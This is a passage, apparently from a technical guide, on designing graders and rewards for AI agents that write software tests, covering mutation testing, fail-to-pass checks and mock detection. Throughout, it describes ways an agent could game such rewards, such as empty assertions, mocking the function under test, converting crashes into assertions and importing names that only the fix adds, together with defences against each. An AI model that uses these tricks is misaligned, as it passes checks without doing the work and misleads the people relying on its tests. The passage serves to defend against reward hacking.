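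| Misnamed mock check | rejects | 0 of 3 | no |
| Sound assertions in a helper | rejects | 3 of 3 | yes |
| `assert fee(60) != fee(10)` | accepts | 3 of 3 | yes |

The check needs only a couple of extra runs per function, while ordinary mutation testing needs one for each small change. *Descartes* (2018), a tool that automates the check for Java, presents it as a possible compromise between coverage, which doesn't account for assertions, and full mutation testing, which takes a lot of computation.

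When the grader replaces a function's body, it is better for the new body to return a plausible value of the right type than a null value. If the grader replaced the body of `fee` with `return None`, then `fee(60) is not None` would fail and look like a real test. The standard procedure has this weakness for methods that return objects, because it makes them return null.

Replacing a function's body with one constant return value is also not enough, because that constant may be correct, like the stub's 0 in the *SWE Atlas* e-mail task. `assert fee(60) == 0` passes when the body is `return 0` and fails when it is `return 1`. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) calls a method partially tested if the tests detect only one of two replacements. A grader could accept a test that detects either replacement and give a higher reward to suites that detect both.

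The grader should also record results for each test. If it checks only whether the suite as a whole fails, adding `assert fee(60) == 0` to the eight empty tests gets the whole file accepted. Calculating coverage only from tests that fail on at least one replaced body is a simple fix.

This check should cover only the functions named in the task, because applying it to every function the tests run would reward agents for tests that developers don't want. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* cites a study of 19 open-source projects in which the median share of pseudo-tested methods was 10.1%, and Vera-Pérez and colleagues found such methods in all 21 projects they examined. They reviewed 101 of these methods with the developers of three projects, who thought only 30 were worth testing better. One of the paper's examples is a list that increases an internal version number whenever someone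 adds an item. A test of adding items may reasonably run that code without checking the number.

Replacing the body doesn't help with tests that only check for a crash. `return 0` never crashes, so a sound test that calls `fee(0)` passes and looks empty. A replacement that raises an error doesn't help either, because all eight empty tests except the one that catches and ignores exceptions would then fail too. If the task concerns a known crash, the grader can run the test on the version that crashes. Otherwise, the grader should probably give such tests no credit and no penalty.

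Even a test that detects both replacements can be very weak. `assert fee(60) != fee(10)` fails whenever `fee` returns the same number for every order, so it fails on `return 0` and on `return 1`. But it kills none of the five mutants, because `fee` still returns different amounts for large and small orders in all of them. It would also pass if `fee` returned 5 for large orders and 0 for small ones.

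## Rejecting tests that mock the code they claim to test

The eight empty tests for `fee` all ran the real function. A test that uses mocks may never run it, or may run it but check something else.

Mocks are appropriate when a test can't practically use the real dependency. For example, a function that takes card payments depends on a bank's server, which may be slow, cost money or fail unpredictably, and a test shouldn't make real payments. The test can replace the server with a mock that immediately returns a preset value or imitates an event that is hard to arrange, such as a timeout. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models and coding agents write mocks, cites earlier research on why developers use them, which found that the real dependency was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable in 83% of the tests with mocks.

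A mock defeats a test when it replaces the behaviour the test is supposed to check. This happens if the mock replaces the function under test, or a dependency that contains all the logic. It also happens if the assertion only confirms that the mock returned the value the test gave it.

### Replacing the function itself

```python
from unittest.mock import patch
import shop

def test_fee():
    with patch("shop.fee", return_value=0):
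        assert shop.fee(60) == 0
```

Inside the `with` block, `patch` replaces `fee` with a mock that returns 0 for any input. The assertion compares that 0 with 0, so the test would still pass if the real function returned 1,000 for every order. The test runs none of the three lines in the body of `fee` and kills none of the five mutants.

A reward for passing on the reference implementation gives full credit to a test that mocks the code it claims to test. It even makes mocking the safest choice, because the agent can set the mock to return whatever value the assertion expects.

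A grader can use coverage to detect the mock if it counts only the lines in the function body. Importing `shop` runs the line `def fee(total):`, so a tool that counts every statement reports 25% coverage instead of zero. The agent can also defeat coverage by calling the real `fee(60)` and `fee(10)` before the `with` block, which raises coverage to 100% even though the assertion still checks only the mock. The replaced-body check still catches this test, because it passes whether the real body is `return 0` or `return 1`.

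### Mocking what the function depends on

Partial mocking is harder to detect. Suppose the shop also has a function that adds up an order, adds the delivery fee and charges the customer:

```python
def checkout(prices, bank):
    total = sum(prices)
    total += fee(total)
    return bank.pay(total)
```

The task is to test that customers pay the right amount, including delivery. Mocking `bank` is reasonable, and all four of these tests do it:

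```python
from unittest.mock import Mock, patch
from shop import checkout

def test_fee_mocked():
    bank = Mock()
    with patch("shop.fee", return_value=0):
        checkout([20, 40], bank)
    bank.pay.assert_called_once_with(60)

def test_bank_answer():
    for prices in ([20, 40], [4, 6]):
        bank = Mock()
        bank.pay.return_value = "accepted"
        assert checkout(prices, bank) == "accepted"

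def test_bank_called():
    for prices in ([20, 40], [4, 6]):
        bank = Mock()
        checkout(prices, bank)
        bank.pay.assert_called_once()

def test_amount_charged():
    for prices, amount in (([20, 40], 60), ([4, 6], 15), ([20, 30], 50)):
        bank = Mock()
        checkout(prices, bank)
        bank.pay.assert_called_once_with(amount)
```

Besides the five mutants of `fee`, the grader plants three faults in `checkout`. One subtracts the delivery fee instead of adding it, one returns without charging the customer, and one charges the customer twice. All four tests pass on the reference implementation.

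| Test | Lines of `checkout` run | Lines of `fee` run | `checkout` mutants killed | `fee` mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee mocked | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Bank's answer | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Bank called | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Amount charged | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 5 |

`test_fee_mocked` replaces the dependency that contains the delivery rule. Because the mock's fee is 0, the test passes whether the code adds the fee or subtracts it. In `test_bank_answer`, all the real code runs and the only mock is a legitimate one, but the assertion checks only the word that the test told the mock to return, so the test would pass no matter what amount the function charged.

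If the grader measures coverage only on `checkout`, all four tests earn the maximum. Including `fee` exposes the first test but not the second or third.

Mutation score does separate the last test from the others, provided that the grader plants faults in `fee` as well as `checkout`. `test_fee_mocked` scores 67% with faults only in `checkout` and 25% with all eight faults. A grader also leaves out the faults in `fee` if it counts only those in lines that the tests run. *Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests* (Zhu, Terragni and colleagues, 2025) counts faults this way to compare two kinds of assertion on the same code, which is a sensible use of the method. In a reward, the same method would let an agent raise its score by mocking code instead of testing it.

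The replaced-body check has the same limit. It accepts all four tests when applied only to `checkout`, because a body of `return 0` neither calls the bank nor returns "accepted". It flags the first three when applied to `fee`.

### Checking that calls happened

`test_bank_called` kills two mutants without checking any amount. The mock records each call, and the assertion requires exactly one, so the test fails if the payment is missing or repeated. This is worth checking, but a test that checks only this would miss every error in the delivery fee.

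But a rule against tests that check only calls would reject `test_amount_charged`, the best of the four. Some behaviour is visible only in a function's calls. Ning and colleagues give the example of a payment function that may try up to three times if the bank's server times out. The test's mock times out once and then accepts. A faulty version contacts the bank a third time after the payment has succeeded. The correct and faulty versions both return true, so an assertion on the result passes for both, and only an assertion that expects exactly two calls exposes the fault.

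Call assertions can also catch a function that skips its work. In *Mimicking Production Behavior with Generated Mocks* (2022), one mutant makes a method return true immediately. The assertion on the result still passes because true is the expected answer, but the assertions on the mocks fail because the expected calls no longer happen.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much such checks contribute to developer-written tests in large Java projects. They took 240 tests that contained both call assertions and assertions on results, made versions with only one kind or neither, and ran them on mutants. Call assertions detected 1,557 mutants, and the assertions on results missed 782 of these. One of the missed faults, in the data-processing system Hadoop, made a login filter send the wrong explanation to a user. The text was sent over the network and never returned to the test, so only a check on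 the call's arguments could detect the fault.

In the same experiment, the tests killed 4,976 mutants, and 2,515 of them (51%) crashed before any assertion ran. A test that checks nothing can therefore kill some mutants and raise its mutation score just by running the code.

A grader should look at what a call assertion checks. In a manual sample, Zhu and colleagues found 179 calls that passed along data computed by the code under test, such as the amount in `bank.pay(total)`. Developers checked the arguments against expected values in 149 of these calls (83%).

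Developers also checked only 9% of the calls made to stand-ins, mostly those that affect something outside the function or happen only under certain conditions. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with an older test generator that checked every call. Earlier research found that 31% of that generator's tests raised false alarms because of excessive mocking. For example, an assertion about the order of internal calls can fail on a correct program that does the same work in a different order.

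### How agents use mocks

In their February 2026 study of over-mocking, Hora and Romain Robbes examined 1,254,878 commits (saved sets of changes) made in 2025 to 2,168 TypeScript, JavaScript and Python repositories. All the repositories contained configuration files for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor. They attributed a commit to an agent if its author or co-author field named one, which gave them 48,563 agent commits.

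They then looked for commits that changed test files and introduced a new name containing a word such as "mock", "stub", "spy", "fake" or "dummy". They inspected 100 of these commits, and 94 contained mocks.

| | Agents | Other authors |
|---|---|---|
| Commits that change tests | 11,035 | 158,326 |
| Of these, commits that add mocks | 3,934 (36%) | 40,966 (26%) |

Some of this gap could come from the kinds of project in which people use agents, so Hora and Robbes also compared agents with other authors within the same repositories. In 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the median share was 36% for agents and 28% for other authors. In 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, it was 27% for agents and 24% for other authors, which they consider a negligible difference. The gap therefore remains in projects that use agents heavily, but it is smaller than in the headline figures.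 Commit size may also explain part of it, since a commit counts if it adds even one mock, and larger commits have more chances to do so.

Hora and Robbes counted mocks without judging whether each was harmful, so a commit that mocks a payment server counts the same as one that mocks `fee`. They suggest that tests with mocks may be easier to generate but less effective at checking real interactions, and they leave the quality of the mocks to future work.

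Ning and colleagues did examine quality, by removing the mocks from tests for 165 functions and classes in Java and Python projects, asking models to put them back, and comparing the results with the originals. On the Java tasks, the model DeepSeek-v4-pro working alone produced passing tests 44.1% of the time. Three coding agents that used the same model but could run the tests and revise their work reached between 71% and 89%.

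Their call assertions did not improve in the same way. The researchers scored how closely these matched the reference assertions in method, arguments and number of calls, with 100 for a perfect match. On the Java tasks, DeepSeek on its own scored 70, and the three agents scored between 57 and 67. An agent's assertion can differ from the reference and still be sound, so a lower score doesn't prove that a test is worse. But being able to rerun a test until it passed evidently helped the agents get tests to pass without helping them match what the developers had checked.

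Neither study trained a model on a test-writing reward, so how often a trained agent would mock the code under test remains unknown.

### Detecting harmful mocks

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* uses a line trace, which records the lines that run during a test, and a grader can do the same. The trace should cover each test separately and include every function whose behaviour the task concerns, such as `fee` in the `checkout` task. It would then expose `test_fee_mocked`. This check can wrongly reject a test that runs the target in a separate process or in compiled code, where the tracer may not see the lines. It also doesn't check assertions, so `test_bank_answer` would pass.

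The grader can also list everything that a test replaces and compare it with the functions named in the task. Searching the test file for `patch("shop.fee")` catches some replacements but misses direct assignments such as `shop.fee = lambda total: 0`, which have the same effect. If the test file imports `fee` directly, the agent can replace the name in the test file instead of the one in `shop`. A safer method is to save a reference to the original function and check, while the test runs, whether both names still refer to it.

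This comparison also rejects some good tests. Some use a spy, a stand-in that records each call and then passes it to the real code. `patch("shop.fee", wraps=shop.fee)` creates one, so `fee` appears on the list of replaced functions even though the trace shows that its real lines ran. A test of a class's retry logic may also need to replace the method of the same class that opens a network connection, and a ban on replacing anything in the class under test would reject that test.

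The grader reruns the test with the bank still mocked but with a spy in place of the `fee` mock, so the real `fee` runs. `test_fee_mocked` still passes because the real fee on an order of 60 is also 0. It now kills two of the five mutants of `fee`. If the test had used an order of 10 with the same mock, it would have expected a payment of 10, and the rerun would have failed because the customer pays 15 with the real fee.

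A test that fails when rerun without its mocks isn't always bad. A retry test, for example, needs a server that times out, which a working server won't do on demand. Removing a mock can also send real e-mails or take real payments. The grader should remove mocks only for functions inside the project that have no outside effects, and treat a failure as a reason to review the test.

The last option is to limit mocks or require a reason for them. A fixed cap works poorly for code that depends on many services. Ning and colleagues' Java reference tests, to which the researchers had added mocks, average 3.4 mock objects each, and the four tests from the database Neo4j average almost nine. A cap of three would reject many of these tests but still allow `test_fee_mocked`, which needs only two mocks.

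A list of permitted mocks for each task works better. The list for `checkout` would contain only `bank`. If the person writing the list forgets a dependency, the grader will wrongly reject tests that mock it, so the agent needs a way to request an addition. A written justification from the agent isn't enough by itself, because training would reward any explanation that the grader accepts.

Instructions to the agent are easier to add but need enforcement. The configuration file of the open-source project browser-use includes an instruction for agents to use real objects in tests and mock only the language model. Hora and Robbes found five agent commits in the project that added mocks, and two of those commits did not seem to involve the language model.

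## Requiring a test to fail on the buggy code and pass on the fixed code

Replacing a function's body shows whether a test fails when the function stops working altogether. Most real bugs are smaller, like the `>` in `fee` that causes it to charge for delivery on an order of exactly 50. A fail-to-pass reward uses a real bug of this kind. It requires tasks with a known fix, and researchers usually find these in a project's history by matching a bug report to the change that resolved it.

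### Running the same tests on two versions

1. The grader takes a clean checkout of the buggy commit, adds the agent's test files, runs them and records the result of each test.
2. It takes a second clean checkout, applies the reference repair, adds the same test files and runs them again.
3. It credits the tests that failed the first time and passed the second.
4. It turns these results into one score for the whole submission. Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026), in *MULTI-SWT-BENCH*, a benchmark of 1,963 real issues in eight programming languages, count a submission as successful if at least one test goes from fail to pass and no test fails on the repaired code.

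The table applies this to `fee`, with `>` in the buggy version and `>=` in the fixed one.

| Test | Buggy version | Fixed version | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight empty tests | passes | passes | 0 |
| `fee` mocked to return 0 | passes | passes | 0 |
| `fee(60) != fee(10)` | passes | passes | 0 |
| `fee(60) == 0` and `fee(10) == 5` | passes | passes | 0 |
| `fee(50) == 5` | passes | fails | 0 |
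| `fee(60) == 0`, `fee(10) == 5` and `fee(50) == 0` | fails | passes | 1 |

The grader can give an empty test zero without working out what is wrong with it, so it doesn't need the syntax rules or lists of permitted mocks from earlier sections to catch these tests. A test without assertions gives the same result before and after the repair, `fee(60) == fee(60)` holds in both versions, and a mock of `fee` returns 0 whichever version is on disk.

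The reward also removes the incentive to copy the code's current output into an assertion, as Codex did when it asserted the wrong area for a circle. Copying was the safe choice when a test only had to pass on the reference code. Under this reward, a copied assertion such as `fee(50) == 5` earns nothing, because it passes on the buggy code and fails on the fixed code.

Tests that only check for a crash are no longer a problem either. If the bug makes `fee(0)` crash, a test that only calls `fee(0)` will fail on the buggy code and pass on the fixed code, so it deserves the reward.

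However, the reward depends only on whether the tests catch this one bug. The suite with `fee(60) == 0` and `fee(10) == 5` would catch plenty of other mistakes, but it earns zero, just like a test that checks nothing. That's reasonable for reproducing a bug report but a poor fit for testing a whole module.

Some precautions are easy to take. Each version needs a fresh sandbox. Otherwise, a test could create a file on its first run and pass on its second because the file exists. A test that fails at random half the time has a one-in-four chance of failing on the buggy version and then passing on the fixed one. Requiring three failures out of three on the buggy version and three passes out of three on the fixed one cuts this to 1 in 64. The agent also mustn't see the repair. Tao and colleagues tell their agent not to read the repository's git history, where the repair might be, but deleting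 the later commits from the sandbox is safer.

### Tests that still earn the reward

A fail-to-pass result proves that the two versions differ in some way that affects the test. The difference doesn't have to be the bug. Suppose the developer who fixed `fee` also moved the threshold into a new constant called `FREE_FROM`:

```python
from shop import FREE_FROM, fee

def test_fee():
    fee(50)
```

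The import fails on the buggy version and works on the fixed one, so the test goes from failing to passing without checking any fee. An ordinary missing import doesn't have this effect, because the package is absent from both versions and the test fails on both. The repair has to remove the error. It can also remove a setup error, for instance if the test loads a settings file that the repair adds.

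An agent is unlikely to guess the name of a constant it has never seen. But some issues ask for a new feature and name the function or option to add. For those issues, a test that only imports the new name would earn the full reward.

A test can also run properly but check something incidental. If the repair raises the shop's version number from 1.3 to 1.4, `assert shop.VERSION != "1.3"` fails before the repair and passes after it. A test that searches the source file for the repaired condition, `total >= 50`, does the same.

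The third weakness, which also affects honest tests, is that a test can earn the full reward by checking only one of the inputs a bug affects. Suppose the buggy version has `total > 60`, so every order from 50 to 60 is wrongly charged 5. `assert fee(52) == 0` fails on this version and passes on the correct one. It also passes on an incomplete fix that changes the line to `total > 50` and still charges for an order of exactly 50.

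These are all constructed examples. There seems to be no published count of how often agents trained on a fail-to-pass reward write such tests.

### What counts as a clean failure

The best defence against tests that fail for the wrong reason is to require a clean failure, meaning that the test ran properly and failed because of what the code under test did. Tao and colleagues contrast this with an operational error, such as a missing package or a fault in the testing machinery. Their harness, the program that runs the tests, reports a pass or fail only if the test files apply, the named tests exist and the run finishes without an operational error.

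The exit code of the test command is not enough to tell whether the code under test behaved wrongly. In one task from the web framework Django, a faulty repair called itself until Python raised a `RecursionError`. This is a failure of behaviour even though no assertion failed, because the source code caused the error. When the same test ran on the reference repair, it passed, but a cleanup command then tried to restore a file from a wrong path and returned an error code. A grader that checked only the exit code would have recorded a failure.

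A grader could sort the results on the buggy version like this:

| What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|
| `fee(50)` returns 5 and the assertion fails | clean failure |
| `fee(50)` raises an error inside `shop.py` | clean failure |
| The test needs a package that isn't installed | operational error |
| The test file doesn't compile, or the named test doesn't exist | operational error |
| The run exceeds its time limit | operational error |
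| The test uses a name that only the repair adds | depends on the task |

The test runner's detailed report contains most of this information. Pytest, for example, records setup, the test itself and cleanup as separate phases, and the error trace shows whether an exception started in the project's code or in the test file.

If a harness treats timeouts as operational errors, it will discard sound tests when the bug is an endless loop, because those tests hang on the buggy version. This happens unless the test sets its own shorter time limit and fails when that limit runs out.

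The last row of the table is harder to settle. If an issue asks for a new function called `member_fee`, even a perfect test fails on the buggy version because the function doesn't exist yet. A grader that rejects every import error would therefore reject every test of a new feature. It could instead add a placeholder `member_fee` to the buggy version that returns a fixed value. A test that only imports the name would then pass on both versions and earn no reward, while a test that checks the function's result would still fail on its assertion in the buggy version.

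Some systems also ask a language model whether the failure fits the bug report. *Issue2Test* (2025), which generates tests from reports, does this for failed assertions and handles crashes and compilation errors in a separate step. The separate step was the main bottleneck, and 27.9% of test cases failed there.

Even a clean failure is weak evidence by itself. `assert fee(10) == 0` fails cleanly on the buggy version only because the expected value is wrong. Running the test on the fixed version catches this mistake, because it fails there too.

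### Testing the tests on other repairs

Tao and colleagues built ExecCritic around these checks and added one for tests that are too narrow. The system has two agents, one that writes tests and one that repairs code. The test agent submits a bundle of three files:

- A patch that adds the tests to the project.
- A command that runs exactly those tests. The harness rejects a command that selects a whole file, class or suite.
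- A contract in JSON, a structured text format, that states which public function or workflow the tests use, what input triggers the bug, what should happen instead, and which part of the issue supports this. The agent also has to list other interpretations it considered and details it chose not to check.

The harness checks that the contract is complete and names the right tests. It doesn't judge whether the contract is true.

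Scoring then takes three stages. First, the harness runs the bundle on the buggy repository. The agent has up to five attempts, with an error report after each unsuccessful one, and the harness keeps the first bundle that fails cleanly. Second, it runs the bundle on the repository with the reference repair, and the agent never sees this result. Third, it runs the bundle on up to eight other attempts to repair the same issue. The benchmark's official tests have already labelled each attempt correct or incorrect, and the researchers removed duplicates. The result of the third stage is the balanced accuracy:

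balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct repairs that pass + share of incorrect repairs that fail)

Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct repairs a test accepts and the share of incorrect repairs it rejects, so a weak test can't score well just because most of the repairs are correct. With seven correct repairs and one incorrect one, a test that accepts everything has an accuracy of 0.875 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5.

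| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid submission | −0.2 |
| Valid, but not a clean failure on the buggy code followed by a pass on the fixed code | 0 |
| Fail-to-pass, balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Fail-to-pass, balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| Fail-to-pass, balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

For example, the version of `fee` with `total > 60` might have eight attempted repairs. Four are correct and express the same rule in different ways, such as `total >= 50` and `50 <= total`. Three of the incorrect ones use `total > 50`, `total >= 55` and `total >= 60`, and the fourth returns 0 for every order.

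| Test | Correct repairs accepted | Incorrect repairs rejected | Balanced accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `fee(52) == 0` | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| `fee(50) == 0` | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| `fee(50) == 0` and `fee(10) == 5` | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1.0 |

All three tests are fail-to-pass, so a plain reward would give each a 1. If they made up a GRPO group, every advantage would be zero. With the tiered reward, the mean is about 0.57 and the advantages are roughly −0.37, −0.07 and +0.43, so training favours the test that checks both sides of the threshold.

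The tiers reduce but don't eliminate the reward for tests that exploit an incidental difference. For example, a test that searches the source for `total >= 50` accepts one of the four correct repairs and rejects all the incorrect ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.625, which earns a reward of 0.2.

If a run on one of the repairs ends in an operational error, the harness excludes the whole rollout from the training update. Otherwise a test could earn credit for "rejecting" a bad repair that merely failed to install. If all the repairs for an issue are correct, or all incorrect, the missing half of the formula counts as zero, so the reward can't exceed 0.2 and breadth earns nothing extra. A length penalty halves the reward of a rollout that takes over eight turns more than the shortest one at the same level, so a thorough test that took longer to write can end up with 0.5.

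The labels depend on the official tests, so if those tests wrongly accept a bad repair, a stricter test loses reward for rejecting it.

*DPIAgent* uses generated repairs to choose among finished tests rather than to train, and it needs no labels. It generates six candidate tests and three possible repairs, then picks the test that goes from failing to passing under the most repairs. With GPT-5, this raised the success rate from 81.76% to 86.17% on 433 Python issues. The method assumes that a test is better if it agrees with several repairs, which fails if the repairs share a mistake.

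### What the training achieved

Tao and colleagues evaluated ExecCritic on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real Python issues. Training raised the test agent's fail-to-pass rate from 22.2% to 62.2%, about level with OpenAI's Codex-5.3 at 61.0% and well below GPT-5.6 Sol at 87.8%. But the training rewarded this result directly, so whether the tests helped another agent is a better indication of their quality.

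The researchers froze each bundle and gave the repair agent the output of the tests, but not the tests themselves. The agent could revise its repair up to five times. The table gives the share of issues the agent resolved, as judged by the official tests.

| Source of the tests | Untrained repair agent | Trained repair agent |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained test agent | 57.3% | 64.6% |
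| Trained test agent | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| Official fail-to-pass tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained agent lowered the repair agent's score by 3.9 points compared with having no tests, even though every test that reached the repair agent had failed cleanly on the buggy code. That is the only check available in real use, before anyone has fixed the bug. After training, the test-writing agent's tests raised the same repair agent's score by 2.9 points, which is good evidence that the tests became more useful for repair and not just better at satisfying the grader. The 72.6% for the two trained agents together also reflects extra computation, since writing tests and revising repairs both take additional model calls.

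Narrow tests still seem to be a problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's own tests improved its repairs by 4.2 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 0.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Official tests improved its repairs on Pro by 11.8 points, so better tests could have helped much more. Pro issues have an average of 14.43 official fail-to-pass tests, compared with 3.03 for Verified issues, and the researchers suggest that a bundle of tests focused on one behaviour misses the others. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

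It's also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the reward, because the choice of example trajectories made a large difference. Reinforcement learning added 22.6 points to the success rate after training on examples from DeepSeek-V4-Flash that included the model's reasoning, but only 0.8 points (from 35.4% to 36.2%) after training on examples from GPT-5.6 Sol without the reasoning. And none of the published comparisons removes balanced accuracy from the reward, so we don't know whether plain fail-to-pass would have done as well.

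The skill, trained only on Python, transferred unevenly to other languages. The success rate was 66.7% on Rust, 58.3% on C++, 26.1% on C and 2.4% on Java.

### Paying for half of the criterion

ExecCritic gives no reward for a test that meets only half of the fail-to-pass condition. Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give partial credit in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation*. Their model reads a problem description and a buggy program, then writes a single input with its expected output. It earns 1 point if the input makes the buggy program give a wrong answer and 1 point if the expected output is correct, and it loses 1 point for an invalid format.

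Suppose the bug in `fee` is the `>`. The test `fee(50) == 0` earns 2 points, and `fee(50) == 5` earns 1 point for finding the right input. `fee(60) == 0` also earns 1 point, although it can't detect the bug, and an agent can reliably earn that point by choosing easy inputs.

The results are consistent with this incentive. On one benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model's expected outputs were correct 39.8% of the time before training and 87.4% after. The share of its inputs that exposed the bug rose much less, from 22.9% to 41.2%. After training, 28.8% of its tests had a correct output and exposed the bug. Another 58.6% had a correct output but missed the bug, and the reward formula gives each of these tests half credit. Predicting outputs may be easier to learn than finding inputs that expose bugs, so these results don't prove that the model was avoiding hard inputs.

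Gan and colleagues treat the two kinds of partial success differently elsewhere in their method. When a test has an input that reveals the bug but the wrong expected output, they show a copy of the model the correct output and train the original to imitate that copy. They also use a second model to score individual reasoning steps, but add those scores only if the test meets both conditions. They added this restriction to limit reward hacking, since the scoring model can misjudge unfamiliar reasoning.

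Partial credit gives a weak model something to learn from when nearly every attempt would otherwise earn zero reward. Training on examples first, as in ExecCritic, solves the same problem without rewarding tests that miss the bug.

### How ordinary attempts go wrong

Many tests fail this criterion without any intent to exploit a reward. SWT-Bench takes real Python issues and applies the fail-to-pass criterion to the tests that a tool writes for them. In *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026) examined 994 tests generated by two tools, AssertFlip and OpenHands, each run with two small OpenAI models. They sorted the 435 tests that failed the criterion by hand.

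| Kind of failure | Tests |
|---|---|
| Environment error before the test ran | 120 |
| Wrong use of a library | 101 |
| Steps that don't trigger the bug | 65 |
| Assertion on the wrong value or state | 58 |
| Wrong input or mock | 35 |
| Correct logic, but output expected in a different format | 26 |
| Misunderstood requirement | 19 |
| No test written, or wrong file path | 11 |

A grader that only required a test to fail on the buggy code would probably reward many of these, including most of the environment errors. The proportions depend heavily on the tool. OpenHands accounted for 115 of the 120 environment errors, 81 of them with GPT-4o-mini, now a very old model.

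Some environment errors aren't the agent's fault. In one case, the project's version of pytest didn't recognise an option in the test command. If the grader's own command had included that option, every rollout on the task would have earned zero. It's worth running the developers' tests through the grader first and dropping any task on which they aren't fail-to-pass. Kusama and colleagues did this and excluded 169 of 2,132 issues.

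They then ran newer agents on 340 issues. The columns show how many submissions survive as the criterion becomes stricter.

| Agent and model | Some test fails on the buggy code | Some test is fail-to-pass | Nothing fails on the fixed code either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 89.1% | 79.4% | 65.3% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 84.1% | 69.1% | 56.5% |
| MOpenHands, Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.3% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
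| MSWE-agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 25.6% | 13.8% | 11.8% |

Even with the three stronger models, about 10 to 16 of every 100 submissions contain at least one test that fails before the repair, but none of those tests pass after it. One agent wrote a test for the search tool ripgrep that expected line numbers in the output, but left out the option that prints them. The test failed before the repair because of the bug, and after it because of the missing line numbers. *Echo* (2026), another system that generates tests from bug reports, also produced tests that failed on repaired code. Most of the failed assertions came from tests that hadn't reproduced the reported behaviour, and other tests failed because they imported pytest in projects that didn't have it installed.

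Measuring coverage wouldn't have identified these failures, because the new tests in Claude Opus 5's unsuccessful submissions still ran an average of 37% of the lines that the fix changed.

Agents also break tests that already work. For an issue in the date library Day.js, an agent submitted an empty test file, which the test runner reports as a failure on both versions of the code. For an issue in the compiler Ponyc, an agent wrote a correct test and then duplicated another test's definition in a later edit, so the final file didn't compile. A grader can't credit the earlier version, but the agent could have caught the mistake by rerunning the tests before submitting.

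The strictest criterion also rejects some good work. An agent wrote four tests for Catch2, a C++ testing framework, and all four were fail-to-pass. But Catch2 has an older test that compares the combined output of many tests with a saved copy. The new tests changed that output, so the older test failed and the submission counted as unsuccessful. For training, recording such side effects separately makes more sense than giving four sound tests the same score of zero as an empty file.

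The web framework Express is a less clear-cut case. The issue asked for errors in asynchronous request handlers to reach the framework's error handling automatically. The agent's first test used a function marked `async`, and it failed on the buggy code and passed on the fixed code. The agent then rewrote the function to satisfy the project's style checker, making it an ordinary function that returns a failed promise, JavaScript's object for a result that arrives later. The reference repair handles only functions marked `async`, so the revised test failed on both versions. Kusama and colleagues count this as a test that lost its intended behaviour. But a broader repair could reasonably have handled both forms, and with that repair as the reference, the same test would have earned the reward.

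## Scoring tests by the planted faults they detect

A mutation reward requires only one working version of the code, in which the grader plants faults, whereas fail-to-pass requires a real bug with a known repair and checks only whether a test detects that bug.

### From mutants to a score

The basic calculation takes a few lines:

```python
def mutation_score(tests, reference, mutants):
    sound = [t for t in tests if passes(t, reference)]
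    killed = [m for m in mutants
              if any(not passes(t, m) for t in sound)]
    return len(killed) / len(mutants)
```

The first step drops tests that fail on the reference implementation. Without it, a test containing only `assert False` would kill every mutant. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (Otterson, 2026) requires each test to pass twice on the unchanged code, to screen out tests that fail at random. Two passes are a weak safeguard, since a test that fails one time in three still has a 4/9 chance of passing both times.

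A tool usually generates the mutants by parsing the code and applying fixed rules, one change at a time. The tool in MIST-RL, Zhu and colleagues' system, has six kinds of rule, which change arithmetic operators, comparisons, logical operators, assignments such as `+=`, constants and signs. The comparison rules target boundaries by changing `<` to `<=`, `>=` or `!=`.

A test with no effective assertion passes on the reference and on every mutant that runs without an error, so it scores zero. The same test would get a full coverage score. Otterson found a suite like this in one of his own projects. It killed none of the 255 mutants of a training script because no test imported the script.

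### Kills that need no assertion

The calculation above counts every failed run as a kill, even a crash. Suppose the tool adds a sixth mutant of `fee` that replaces `50` with `None`. Comparing a number with `None` raises an error in Python, so a test that only calls `fee(60)` now kills one mutant in six and scores 17%.

In the Java experiment on mock assertions described earlier, 51% of the killed mutants crashed before any assertion ran. MIST-RL's published algorithm still counts any failing run as a kill.

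*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* measured the effect of this choice in training. Its standard reward credits a kill only when an assertion fails. When crashes also earned credit, the share of issues the agent resolved fell from 43.0% to 39.6%, and the share of correct repairs among those its tests accepted fell from 41.7% to 33.0%. The experiment didn't count empty tests, but it is good evidence that rewarding crashes makes tests worse.

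Counting timeouts as detections creates the same loophole. If a loop ends when a counter reaches ten, changing `count += 1` to `count -= 1` makes it run forever, and any test that calls the function hits the time limit. Nobody seems to have published how much reward trained agents collect this way.

Requiring a failed assertion closes most of the gap, but an agent can turn a crash into one:

```python
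def test_crash_as_assertion():
    try:
        fee(60)
    except Exception:
        assert False
```

This test doesn't check any fee, yet its assertion fails on the `None` mutant. A sturdier defence is for the grader to run each mutant on a few ordinary inputs before training and remove any that crash or hang. Mutants that crash only on unusual inputs can stay, because finding those inputs takes some skill.

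### Mutants that are too easy or impossible to kill

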